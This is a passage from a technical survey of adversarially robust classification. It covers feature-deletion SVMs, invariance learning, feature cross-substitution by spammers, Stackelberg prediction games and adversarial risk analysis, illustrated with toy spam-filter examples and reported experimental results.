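$$\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge Kz_i+\sum_j v_{ij},\quad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_iw_jx_{ij},\quad v_{ij}\ge 0.$$

This is a single quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software finds its exact optimum. Globerson and Roweis call the method FDROP. It scales poorly because every feature of every training example adds a variable, and they put its practical limit at around a thousand examples and a thousand features.

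Globerson and Roweis also considered an opponent who must delete the same $K$ features from every input, as when spammers drop a word from a whole campaign. This is less pessimistic, and the problem is still convex in the weights. But because the opponent's choice now affects all the examples together, he can no longer find the best deletion by sorting contributions. Globerson and Roweis knew no better method than trying every set of $K$ features, which is impractical when $K$ is around ten, as their experiments often required.

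### Random deletions and unfamiliar inboxes

Globerson and Roweis also tested twelve pairs of digits that an ordinary SVM confused more than 5% of the time, taken from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained on 50 images per digit and then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. As more pixels were deleted, FDROP's error rose more slowly than the ordinary SVM's. They set $K$ using validation images with the same number of deletions as the test images. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best value was 25, lower than 50 because the test deleted pixels at random, which does less harm than deleting pixels chosen by an opponent.

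On Spambase, with only 50 training messages, FDROP beat the ordinary SVM even when no features were deleted. On 5,000 messages from one author's mailbox, with 185 terms as features, FDROP did better until about 20 terms were deleted. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than labelling every message legitimate.

Globerson, Roweis and two colleagues report a much larger spam test in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). The training set held 4,000 emails from a single inbox, the test set held 7,500 from three others, and the vocabulary had 206,908 words. The quadratic program would have needed more than 800 million variables, so they used a bundle method, which needs only the value and slope of the loss at each trial set of weights. To compute them, the algorithm deletes the $K$ largest contributions from each example. Each slope gives a straight-line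 lower bound on the loss, and the next trial weights minimise the highest of these bounds plus the usual penalty on large weights. The computation per step grows only in proportion to the size of the data, and a few hundred steps were enough.

With $K=14$, accuracy rose from 77.2% for the ordinary SVM to 86.6%. The test messages had no deletions, so this gain comes from coping with differences between people's mail. It is good evidence that the classifier generalises better, but it doesn't measure resistance to a spammer who adapts to the filter. The chapter also warns that preparing for deletions can lower accuracy when none occur or when training data are plentiful, and recommends including $K=0$ among the values to try on validation data.

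### From deletions to any change with a computable worst case

*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) replaces deletion with any set $S$ of transformations that the user can search. The set has to be local, since a slightly rotated 6 is still a 6 but one rotated far enough becomes a 9. Similarly, a spammer can write "V1agra" for "Viagra", but one substitution and one insertion can turn "Viagra" into "diagram". The set may also depend on the label, since mirroring preserves an 8 but not a 2.

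For two classes, their loss on an example is

$$\max_{s\in S}\;\max\big(0,\;\Delta(s)-y\,f_w(s(x))\big),$$

where $s(x)$ is the transformed copy and $\Delta(s)$ is the cost of getting it wrong. If $\Delta(s)$ is always 1, this is the largest hinge loss on any copy. Leaving the input unchanged counts as one of the transformations.

As with norm-bounded changes, the loss is convex in the weights, however complicated the transformations are. Even a rotated image, whose pixels change in an intricate way, is just another list of numbers. Training therefore has no poor local optima, provided that one can find the maximum.

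The set of copies may be huge or infinite, so Teo and colleagues use column generation. The algorithm keeps a short list of copies for each example and repeats these steps:

1. A search routine, the oracle, finds the copy of the example with the largest loss under the current classifier.
2. If this loss exceeds the largest one on the example's list by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the algorithm adds the copy to the list.
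3. It retrains the classifier on the listed copies and moves to the next example.
4. It stops after a full pass that adds nothing.

Each new copy adds a constraint to the original problem and a variable, or column, to its dual. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and Teo and colleagues state that a finer analysis improves this bound to $1/\varepsilon$. Only the worst copy of each example counts towards the sum here, whereas retraining on simulated attacks usually adds each attack as a new example with its own term.

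The cost $\Delta(s)$ lets the user discount extreme transformations, such as a photograph so overexposed that it is nearly impossible to label. Suppose an image has a margin of 1.4, a slightly rotated copy has 0.8 and a strongly rotated copy has 0.2. Without a discount, the strong rotation sets the loss at 0.8. If its cost is only 0.3, its loss falls to 0.1 and the slight rotation sets the loss at 0.2. But the discount lowers only the margin that the classifier must reach, so a strongly rotated copy with a margin of −2 would still have a loss of 2.3 and dominate training. Teo and colleagues gave every transformation the full cost in their experiments, so they did not test the discount.

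### Rescaled word counts

For spam, Teo and colleagues let the opponent multiply up to $K$ word counts by a factor between $l$ and $u$. Setting $l=0$ and $u=1$ gives feature deletion. The oracle sorts the contributions, then compares the opponent's gain from shrinking the largest with the gain from inflating the most negative.

In the example with contributions of 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, if $l=0.5$ and $u=8$, halving the first contribution lowers the margin by 0.6, but multiplying the last by 8 lowers it by 0.7. This opponent therefore starts with the last feature, which the deleting opponent does not delete. After both changes the margin is 0.8.

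The table gives accuracy in percent on the three unfamiliar inboxes. Both sets of results use the same emails, but the *Dataset Shift* chapter records only whether each word occurs and scales every message to the same length.

| Training loss | Teo and colleagues | *Dataset Shift* chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75 | 77.20 |
| Worst-case deletion ($K=14$) | 81.73 | 86.63 |
| Worst-case rescaling ($K=10$, $l=0.5$, $u=8$) | 83.71 | not tested |

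Allowing for rescaled counts adds 2 points to what deletion achieves, while the change in preprocessing adds nearly 5. Rescaling leaves a count of zero at zero, so the modelled opponent can repeat innocent words but can't add new ones, although Teo and colleagues mention that spammers do add them. Zhou and colleagues' restrained attacker with $C_\delta = 1$ has the same limitation.

### Transformed copies and invariant kernels

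A simpler way to teach an invariance is to transform the training examples and add all the copies to the training set. Teo and colleagues compared this with their method on MNIST, using 10 to 50 images per digit and a Gaussian kernel. They chose twenty transformations: twelve shifts of one or two pixels, two rotations by 10 degrees, two changes of size and four shears.

Both approaches made clearly fewer errors than an SVM trained on the original images alone. They differed mainly in the number of support vectors, the training points with non-zero coefficients in the kernel SVM's score. The worst-case loss needed about half as many as adding every copy did. The test images were the standard ones, with no added transformations, so this experiment, too, measures how well the classifier learns from few examples.

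An older shortcut trains a classifier once, then adds transformed copies of only its support vectors for a second round of training. This keeps the training set small, but Teo and colleagues object that nobody knows what objective it minimises. Their method generates the copies it needs while minimising a stated loss.

One can also build the invariance into the kernel, so that an image and its shifted copy count as similar. Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space*, point out that such kernels exist for groups of transformations but rely on random sampling to keep computation manageable. In a group, every transformation has an inverse, as a shift to the left undoes a shift to the right. Deleting a word has no inverse, because one can't tell from the altered message which word is missing. Invariance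 under a whole group can also be too broad, since a classifier that ignores all rotations can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

Ma and colleagues instead add a penalty on how far the classifier's output departs from the invariance. An earlier version of their approach could penalise only sums of squared violations. The 2020 version can also penalise the largest violation, which they consider more sensible when there are very many invariances. Fitting a classifier directly with this penalty may no longer be a convex problem in its coefficients, so they also give a convex method for computing a new representation of each input, which other learning algorithms can use. This kind of penalty can discourage a change in the score even when the input stays safely on the correct side of the threshold, whereas the worst-case hinge loss ignores such changes.

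### Features of unequal value

FDROP charges the opponent the same for every deletion. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, extending work that Dekel and Shamir published in 2008, give each feature $j$ a value $v_j$ and let the opponent delete any set with a total value of at most $N$. Let $V(J)$ be the total value of the features $J$ that survive, and let $P$ be the total value of all features minus $N$. For each example, the learner requires

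$$y\Big(b+\sum_{j\in J}w_jx_j\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{V(J)}{P}-\xi$$

for every set $J$ that the opponent may leave. It minimises the average of the shortfalls $\xi$, while keeping every weight between $-C$ and $C$.

With ten features of value 1 and $N=3$, the classifier must reach a margin of 1 on any seven surviving features and about 1.43 on all ten, so the required margin is larger when fewer features are deleted. The bound on the weights makes the problem a linear program, and Sec-SVM later used the same kind of bound.

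The program has a constraint for every possible deletion, but duality again reduces it to a size proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. The smaller program is exact if every value is 0 or 1. Otherwise, for inputs of norm at most 1, its optimal average loss is too high by at most $C$. Dekel and colleagues wrote a special solver for it, though MNIST still required a server with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their second algorithm needs far less memory. It reads one example at a time, deletes the worst features, adjusts the weights if the loss is positive, and then averages the weights from all the steps.

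They also bound the error on new inputs after the worst deletions, which Globerson and Roweis do not. The bound loosens as the number of features grows. If all features have the same value, the bound's simpler form exceeds 100% unless there are nearly three times as many training examples as features, so it could be informative for Spambase, which has about 80 messages per feature, but not for 4,000 emails with 206,908 words as features.

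The same program covers corrupted features when the opponent chooses which features to corrupt but random noise with a mean of zero replaces their values. Positive and negative errors then partly cancel, so the total disturbance from $N$ features grows only like $\sqrt{N}$. The restriction to random noise matters for security because an attacker who also sets the values can push them all in the same direction, making the disturbance grow like $N$.

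A small experiment by Dekel and colleagues shows how an ordinary SVM fails when features are deleted. They generated data with 20 informative features, flipped 20% of the labels, and then added two features that each copied the label. Both the SVM and the linear program made no errors when one copy was missing at test time. When both were missing, the SVM's error was 47.7%, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the copies. The linear program's error was 22%, where the best possible error was about 20%.

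Their main tests are closer to evasion than the earlier ones, because the simulated opponent looks at the weights and deletes the features with the largest contribution per unit of value until his budget runs out. The new algorithms did about as well as a fast version of FDROP on Spambase and a set of breast-cancer records. They did clearly better on MNIST and another set of digits, averaged over all 45 pairs of digits. Dekel and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in images, which contain many features that can substitute for one another.

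The digit results depend on the feature values, however. Dekel and colleagues set each value according to how much information the feature carries about the label, so deleting the most useful pixels uses up the most budget. They justify this by arguing that an engineer could install more reliable sensors for important pixels, but in spam a word isn't harder to leave out just because it is informative to the filter. When every pixel on MNIST had the same value, even a small budget let the opponent severely degrade all the classifiers.

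### Training for typical deletions

Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, argue that the worst case is very unlikely in practice and takes too much computation to prepare for, so they minimise the average loss over random corruption instead. In the four-feature example, there are six ways to delete two features. The worst gives a hinge loss of 0.7, but the average over all six is 0.2.

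One could approximate the average by adding many randomly corrupted copies to the training set, at a cost that grows with the number of copies. Van der Maaten and colleagues calculate it directly for several losses. Suppose each feature is deleted with probability $q$ and otherwise multiplied by $1/(1-q)$, which keeps its average unchanged. For the squared loss, the expected value over the corrupted inputs $\tilde x$ is then

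$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\tilde x-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2+\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2 .$$

The second term penalises large weights, more heavily for features with large values. Training with it is equivalent to training on infinitely many corrupted copies, and takes about as much computation as ordinary regularised regression. The logistic loss has no such exact formula, so training minimises an upper bound instead, which takes about ten times the usual computation per step.

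Training on random deletions cut the test error by up to 22% on Amazon product reviews, where the task was to tell positive from negative. The best deletion rates were around 80 to 90%, and the error rose steeply beyond 90%. Van der Maaten and colleagues suggest that few words in a review express a judgement, so heavy deletion makes the classifier less sensitive to the other words. Training on random deletions also made digit classifiers substantially more robust to randomly missing pixels in the test images.

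These are good reasons to prefer the average for failing sensors and for ordinary variation in language. They don't apply to an attacker who knows the weights, because he will choose the deletion with the loss of 0.7 every time. The argument against worst-case training is stronger for the spam results on unfamiliar inboxes, where no attacker was deleting words and the gain came from better generalisation.

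### When nobody can find the worst change

Worst-case training works only as well as its oracle, the procedure that finds the most damaging change to each example. Sorting is enough for a linear classifier whose features the opponent can delete or rescale independently. The oracle can also try all twenty digit transformations, but these are applied only one at a time. Combining a shift, a rotation, a change of size and a shear gives 584 altered versions of each image, and finer steps multiply that number. No comparable procedure finds the most damaging way to reword an email or rewrite a program.

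A weaker search can still supply useful training examples, but without the guarantee. Column generation stops when the oracle finds no copy with a much larger loss, so if the oracle misses one, the final classifier may be easy to evade. Convexity then ensures only that the classifier is the best against the copies on the lists.

Kernels make this search harder too. Deleting a feature changes the input's similarity to every support vector, so the damage is no longer the sum of each deleted feature's separate contribution. Globerson and Roweis left this case open. Teo and colleagues could use a Gaussian kernel for digits because they had only a short list of transformations to try.

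The changes the opponent is allowed to make must also resemble what real attackers do. In the deletion model, a spammer who removes "cash" puts nothing in its place, whereas a real spammer would probably replace it with "money".

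## Attackers who replace one feature with an equivalent one

In feature cross-substitution, an attacker replaces one feature with another that achieves much the same end, such as "cash" with "money". Li and Vorobeychik introduced the term in a 2014 paper. A spammer can use synonyms, transpose letters ("claerance" for "clearance") or type a zero for the letter "o". Unix commands also have substitutes. Someone can read a text file with less, more or cat, and can copy a file with either "cp file1 file2" or "cat file1 > file2". A detector trained to identify malicious scripts by their use of cp will miss one that copies files with cat.

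### What a swap costs

Under Lowd and Meek's weighted distance, $\sum_i a_i|x'_i-x_i^A|$, replacing "cash" with "money" counts as two changes, because one word disappears and another appears. Deleting "cash" counts as only one. For the spammer, however, the replacement is the smaller change, because the message with "money" still makes his offer.

Li and Vorobeychik therefore give each feature $i$ an equivalence class $F_i$, which contains the feature and everything that can stand in for it. Their cost function is

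$$c(x',x^A)=\sum_i\;\min_{j\in F_i:\;x'_j\ne x^A_j} a_i\,|x'_j-x^A_i| .$$

The minimum covers only the members of the class that the attacker changed. If he changed none, the term is zero. Suppose every $a_i$ is 1 and the spammer replaces "cash" with "money". The term for "cash" is 0 because "money" is now present, as "cash" was before, and the term for "money" is 0 because "cash" is now absent, as "money" was. The swap therefore adds nothing to the total.

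The table applies both cost functions to a message containing only "cash" and "winner". In the toy filter, each of these words has a weight of 1.5, "meeting" has a weight of −1.5, and the offset is −1.2. We assume that "champion" can replace "winner", and that "money" and "champion" have zero weight.

| Altered message | Distance-based cost | Equivalence-based cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| winner | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
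| cash, winner, meeting | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| money, winner | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| money, champion | 4 | 0 | −1.2 |

Under the distance-based cost, a spammer with a budget of 1 cannot evade this filter. If swaps are free, he can replace both words and get through. The even weights that stop a spammer who can change only one word therefore don't stop one who can reword the whole message.

The formula overstates the difficulty of padding a message, where the attacker adds a word without removing one. If a message contains no member of a class of three, adding one member counts as 3, because each of the three features registers the same mismatch.

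Li and Vorobeychik simulated attacks on Enron emails in which the attacker could make substitutions only by altering letters. Evasion used significantly less of the attacker's budget under the equivalence-based function, and the difference grew with the size of the equivalence classes. A threat model that measures plain distance would therefore overestimate how often a limited budget prevents evasion.

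Assuming that swaps are free goes to the opposite extreme, because some readers will not trust a message that advertises "V1agra". NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews with it, and one reviewer asked whether heavily altered spam would eventually stop fooling anyone. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the definition of the classes should take account of this, and that they had capped the attacker's cost for the same reason. The cap was a guess, because they considered it an open question how the response to an email depends on its wording.

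### Why a filter under attack needs more features

Designers of classifiers usually discard features that add little. A classifier with too few features misses real patterns, and one with too many fits chance patterns in its training data, so the best number usually lies in between. Li and Vorobeychik tested whether evasion changes that number.

They ranked words by the difference between their frequency in spam and in legitimate mail. If "cash" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages, it scores 0.18. If "money" occurs in 12% and 8%, it scores 0.04. A filter restricted to the highest-ranking words keeps "cash" and discards "money", so a spammer can replace "cash" with "money", a word that doesn't affect the message's spam score.

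The experiment used three datasets and five-fold cross-validation.

| Data | Training examples | Test examples | Features tried | Balance of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 | 2,000 | 5 to 1,000 | equal |
| Ling-spam | 1,158 | 289 | 5 to 500 | 5 legitimate to 1 spam |
| Internet advertisements | 476 | 119 | 5 to 200 | 4 advertisements to 1 other |

On each dataset, Li and Vorobeychik trained naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and a neural network. The simulated attacker ran an extended version of Lowd and Meek's procedure with no limit on queries. Its cost function was either the distance-based one or the equivalence-based one, which treated words up to two letters apart as equivalent.

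The number of features that gave the lowest error tended to be higher under attack than without an attack, whichever cost function the attacker faced. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), a journal article that extends the earlier paper, also allowed changes of three and four letters on the Enron data. The error of all four learners rose as the classes of equivalent features grew.

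More features probably help because a larger vocabulary is more likely to include the substitutes as well as the original words, and because it can spread the score over more words, so that the attacker has to change more of them. But including "money" protects the filter only if training gives that word a positive weight. If legitimate messages often mention money, the weight may be close to zero or negative, and the swap works as well as before.

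The evidence for the shift is less clear than the paper suggests. A reviewer looked at the same graphs and saw no shift in most of them. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the error without an attack is often nearly flat over a range of feature counts, and that they took the smallest count at which it reached its minimum. They also said they did not claim the shift was universal, and pointed to a case without one. Choosing the smallest count makes a shift easier to find, since a larger count in the flat range would have given nearly the same error. The flat range also means that a defender can often use more features and lose hardly any accuracy on unaltered mail.

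Whether more features help also depends on the attacker. In experiments on sparse SVMs by Demontis, Russu and colleagues, more features helped when the attacker changed a few features completely, in agreement with Li and Vorobeychik, but fewer weights worked better when he changed every feature slightly. The choice of features matters as well as their number. The 2018 article cites a 2015 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that selects features for both accuracy on ordinary data and security against evasion. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) look for features that an attack must keep in order to work.

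### One feature for each class

The simplest remedy is equivalence-based classification, in which the designer groups equivalent features and replaces each group with a single meta-feature. For yes/no features, the meta-feature is 1 if any member of the group is present. For word counts, it is the group's total count. A spam filter with one meta-feature for "cash" and "money" gives a message the same score after an attacker swaps one word for the other. Any standard learning algorithm can train such a filter.

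However, a classifier that merges equivalent features can no longer learn from the differences between them. Suppose "clearance" occurs in 5% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, while the misspelling "claerance" occurs in another 5% of spam and in no legitimate mail. The misspelling is strong evidence of spam. If the filter merges the two words, the resulting meta-feature occurs in 10% of both kinds of mail and can't help tell them apart.

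Classes based only on spelling also merge unrelated words. "Case" differs from "cash" by one letter and from "cure" by two, but "cash" and "cure" differ by three. A rule that groups words differing by at most two letters therefore doesn't divide the vocabulary into separate classes, and the designer has to decide where one class ends and the next begins.

Li and Vorobeychik tested the method in 2014 against an attacker who could make only a limited number of queries and changes. On the Enron emails, the method often did significantly better than two game-theoretic filters. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, but an ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error there, so there was less to gain from ignoring substitutions.

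### Stackelberg prediction games

The two filters in that comparison came from *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011). The learner again moves first, but it predicts how senders will react to each possible filter instead of merging features in advance. The player who replies, called the data generator, represents all senders, honest and malicious.

Each player has his own loss. A spammer wants his mail delivered, which is not quite the opposite of what the filter's operator wants, since the operator also worries about blocking honest mail and about overfitting. If all messages count equally, the data generator changes each $x_i$ to the $x'_i$ that minimises

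$$\ell_A\big(f_w(x'_i)\big)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert x'_i-x_i\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\ell_A$ is his loss from a high spam score, and a larger $\rho$ makes changes more expensive.

Two-level problems of this kind are hard in general, even if everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found an exception. If features can take any real value and $\ell_A$ is smooth and convex, the best reply always has the form $x'_i=x_i+\tau_i w$. The sender moves straight along the weight vector, and a single number $\tau_i$ says how far. Setting the slope of his objective to zero gives

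$$\tau_i=-\frac1\rho\,\ell_A'\big(f_w(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert_2^2\big).$$

The learner adds one such equation per message to its own problem and solves for $w$ and all the $\tau_i$ together. This gives a single-level problem, but it is generally not convex, so standard solvers find only a local optimum.

The simplest choice is $\ell_A(z)=z$, where the sender always wants a lower score. Then $\tau_i=-1/\rho$ for every message. With $\rho=5$ and the toy weights of 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, the message "cash winner" becomes 0.7 of "cash", 0.7 of "winner" and 0.3 of "meeting", and its score falls from 1.8 to 0.45. A learner that allows for this reply in effect requires a larger margin from spam and a smaller one from legitimate mail.

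With the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^z)$, senders whose mail already looks harmless gain little by changing it, because the slope of the loss falls from 0.88 at a score of 2 to 0.12 at −2. The model therefore predicts that honest senders will mostly leave their mail alone, even though this is not built in as an assumption. In one experiment with $\rho=4$, the predicted changes to a spam message averaged 14.6 added and 17.6 deleted words, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for a legitimate message.

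Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four email collections of 75,000 to 170,000 messages. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on the later ones, split chronologically into 20 blocks per collection. The filter based on the logistic loss did significantly better than an ordinary SVM in 69 of the 80 blocks and significantly worse in 6. It also beat Teo and colleagues' SVM with rescaled word counts by 30 to 18. It beat a filter based on a game in which both sides move at once by only 16 to 14, so the order of moves mattered little. On a collection that covered only a few months, the game-based filters had hardly any advantage over ordinary logistic regression.

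These tests used real mail, so they reflect how spam changed over the years. However, the spammers were not responding to the filters being tested, and spam also changes for other reasons. The results support using the game-based filters to prepare for future mail, but they don't measure how well the filters resist an attacker who studies them.

### Faster solutions for the continuous game

Later work made a special case of this game much faster to solve. Both sides have a squared loss, and the sender wants the prediction for his data to be $z_i$ instead of the true value $y_i$. His best reply turns the prediction $w\cdot x_i$ into

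$$\frac{w\cdot x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the cost of changes. If the honest prediction is 2 and the sender wants 0, he achieves 1 when $\alpha=1$ and 0.5 when $\alpha=3$. Larger weights give him more leverage.

Bishop and colleagues published a method in 2020 that finds the global optimum by bisection, but each step was expensive. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) replaced the search with a single convex program. This still required breaking a large matrix down into its eigenvectors, a step that *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) avoided by changing the variables to

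$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

The squared lengths of $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$ always add up to 1, and the learner's error is an ordinary sum of squares in the new variables. The game therefore reduces to least squares on the surface of a sphere. The running time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the data, which suits text, where most entries are zero.

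Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve the sphere problem by repeating three steps that take little computation: solving a linear system whose matrix never changes, rescaling a copy of the solution to length 1, and updating a correction for the difference between the two. They report the same accuracy as earlier solvers in much less time, especially on sparse data with many features.

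Their argument for global optimality is weaker. They show that the algorithm approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, and conclude that these points are globally optimal, but this does not follow on a sphere. For example, the function $10r_1^2+r_2^2+0.1r_2$ has its global minimum on the unit circle, 0.9, at (0, −1), but the point (0, 1) satisfies the same conditions and is a local minimum with a value of 1.1.

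These methods are fast, but they don't handle word substitutions. They all rely on features that can take any value and on a squared-distance penalty for changing them, so they cannot represent a sender who must use either "cash" or "money" and finds the two equally good.

### A game with yes/no features

Li and Vorobeychik's Stackelberg multi-adversary model (SMA) keeps the order of moves but allows yes/no features and almost any cost function. It trains a linear classifier by minimising the adversarial risk, using the hinge loss, an L1 penalty on the weights and a constant that balances wrongly blocked mail against missed spam. The L1 penalty pushes the classifier towards using fewer features, while the attackers' responses push it towards using more, so training determines the number automatically.

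The difficulty is to describe the replies with linear constraints. Li and Vorobeychik start from a list of candidate messages $T_a$ that an attacker might send. For each candidate, a binary variable $r_a$ is 1 if the filter lets it through. For each attacker $i$ and candidate $a$, another binary variable $z_{ia}$ is 1 if he chooses that candidate. He chooses exactly one, so $\sum_a z_{ia}=1$. If $c_{ia}$ is the candidate's cost to him, the constraint

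$$\sum_a z_{ia}c_{ia}\;\le\; c_{ia'}+M(1-r_{a'})\quad\text{for every } a'$$

keeps him from paying more than necessary. $M$ is a very large number, so the constraint has no effect when the filter blocks $a'$.

Suppose the attacker starts with "cash winner", each change costs 1, and the list contains "winner", "winner meeting" and "meeting". The toy filter scores them 0.3, −1.2 and −2.7. Only the last two get through, at costs of 2 and 3, so the attacker should send "winner meeting". The constraint alone would also let him pick "winner", which costs only 1 but which the filter blocks. The program therefore also needs the condition $z_{ia}\le r_a$. The 2018 article states this requirement in words but omits it from the printed program.

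If the chosen message exceeds his budget, the program uses his original message instead. The attacker's score then contains products of the binary $z_{ia}$ and the unknown weights. To remove them, Li and Vorobeychik replace each product $z_{ia}w_j$ with a new variable $m$ and require

$$-Mz_{ia}\le m\le Mz_{ia},\qquad w_j-M(1-z_{ia})\le m\le w_j+M(1-z_{ia}).$$

If $z_{ia}=0$, the first pair of inequalities forces $m=0$. If $z_{ia}=1$, the second pair forces $m=w_j$. The same method works for the products of $r_a$ and the weights. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

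Written out in full, this program is hopelessly large. With $n$ yes/no features there are $2^n$ possible messages, so 30 features already mean about a billion candidates for each attacker. Li and Vorobeychik reduce the number of attackers by grouping the malicious training messages into 100 clusters and letting the average of each cluster represent its members. To reduce the number of candidates, they use constraint generation, which adds constraints only as the current solution turns out to need them:

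1. Start with a few random candidate messages and solve the MILP.
2. For each of the 100 representative attackers, search for the best reply to the current weights.
3. Add any new replies to the list of candidates and solve the MILP again.
4. Stop when the search finds no new reply.

In the experiments, 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the best achievable error and saved a lot of time. The data probably contained few distinct kinds of spammer, as a reviewer suspected and Li and Vorobeychik agreed. However, they clustered by L2 distance, which places "cash winner" and "money champion" far apart even though the two messages are equivalent under the attacker's cost function.

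The 2014 paper describes the result as locally optimal, which is safer than the 2018 article's description of the method as exact. Constraint generation can find the true optimum when the opponent maximises the learner's loss, as in Teo and colleagues' method, because adding an attack to the list can then only raise the loss. But an SMA attacker minimises his own cost. An attack with a lower cost that is missing from the list may harm the learner less than the listed ones, so the MILP can overestimate the loss of a good set of weights and reject it. The search for the attacker's replies is also approximate.

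### How well the game worked, and on how many features

The 2014 experiments compared SMA with an ordinary SVM, equivalence-based classification, and Brückner and Scheffer's linear and logistic filters. SMA had the lowest error on all three datasets, by a wide margin. On Ling-spam, the trained classifier used more features as the attacker's query budget rose, as expected from the feature-reduction experiment.

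The test favoured SMA, which was trained against the same kind of attacker it faced in the test, while Brückner and Scheffer's filters assumed a different kind. The attackers were also weak, because they could send only 5 or 10 queries, whereas the median attack in Lowd and Meek's experiments needed 10,000 or more.

In the 2018 article, Li and Vorobeychik made the attacker stronger by letting him see the classifier and its scores. They also added a baseline, an SVM that penalises the largest weight. Earlier theory recommends this SVM as a defence against attackers who change a few words, but SMA significantly outperformed it as well.

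The article also adds a second type of attacker, who resembles the one that Biggio and colleagues prefer. He minimises $\min\{0,f(x')\}+c(x',x^A)$, so he keeps lowering his score after he has got through, as long as the reduction is greater than the added cost. If each change to "cash winner" costs 0.5, the first type of attacker stops after two changes, with a score of −1.2. The second type makes a third change because it lowers the score by another 1.5.

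SMA's main weakness is that it can handle only a small number of features. The 2014 paper says that clustering and constraint generation allow it to handle realistic problems, but Li and colleagues wrote two years later that it can solve instances with only 10 to 30 features, and the 2018 article puts the limit at dozens. This is a problem for a defence against substitution because the feature-reduction experiment, which used up to 1,000 features, suggests that filters under attack need more features. According to the 2018 article, retraining on simulated attacks performs nearly as well as SMA and scales to thousands of features.

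Attackers who change a few yes/no features can still evade much larger classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) introduces an attack designed for such features and tests it on the MalScan malware dataset. Against four advanced defences, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features, and every time when allowed up to 20 changes. Existing attacks for yes/no features did less well, so earlier tests may have overstated how strong these defences were.

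### When the defender does not know the attacker's costs

SMA requires a penalty for every possible change, and Brückner and Scheffer's game requires the sender's loss and his penalty for making changes, but a real defender doesn't know these values. Naveiro and colleagues use adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender assigns probabilities to whatever he doesn't know about the attacker and works out how likely each attack is.

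Like Dalvi and colleagues' filter, theirs works backwards from each incoming message $x'$ to every message $x$ that a spammer could have turned into it, using a model of unaltered mail such as naive Bayes. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it flags $x'$ when

$$p(\text{spam})\sum_x p(x\to x')\,p(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;p(\text{legitimate})\,p(x'\mid\text{legitimate}),$$

where $p(x\to x')$ is the probability that a spammer whose ideal message is $x$ sends $x'$.

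To estimate this probability, the defender simulates attackers, usually 1,000 of them, by randomly drawing each one's gains, costs, appetite for risk and expected chance of detection. The defender then computes the best attack for each attacker. If 600 of the 1,000 simulated spammers turn $x$ into $x'$, the estimated probability is 0.6.

Suppose the message "winner meeting" arrives. With the prior probabilities included, the model gives 0.010 for legitimate mail with these words, 0.002 for spam that always contained both, and 0.020 for spam that originally contained only "winner". An ordinary filter compares 0.002 with 0.010 and lets the message through. If 60% of the simulated spammers who had only "winner" add "meeting", and those who already had both words change nothing, the total for spam is 0.002 + 0.6 × 0.020 = 0.014, and the filter blocks the message. If only 30% add it, the total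 is 0.008 and the message passes. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's costs, so in their method the probability of each such change is either 0 or 1.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the new filter on Spambase, using 54 words as yes/no features. The simulated spammer could add one word to each message. Over 100 random splits of the data, naive Bayes classified 76.1% of the messages correctly under attack, and the new filter 91.9%. When the spammer could add two words, a faster version of the new filter scored 90.4% on Spambase (naive Bayes scored 72.4%), 82.4% on Enron email (53.4%) and 95.8% on Ling-spam (80.0%). Naive Bayes missed every spam message in the Enron and Ling-spam collections.

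On Spambase, the new filter was more accurate under attack than naive Bayes was on unaltered mail, mainly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. The filter is built on the assumption that a spammer would almost certainly have disguised his message, so it treats a message that looks like undisguised spam as probably legitimate. This works when every spammer responds to the filter as the model predicts. A spammer who never disguised his messages would benefit from the same assumption, but the experiment did not include any such spammers.

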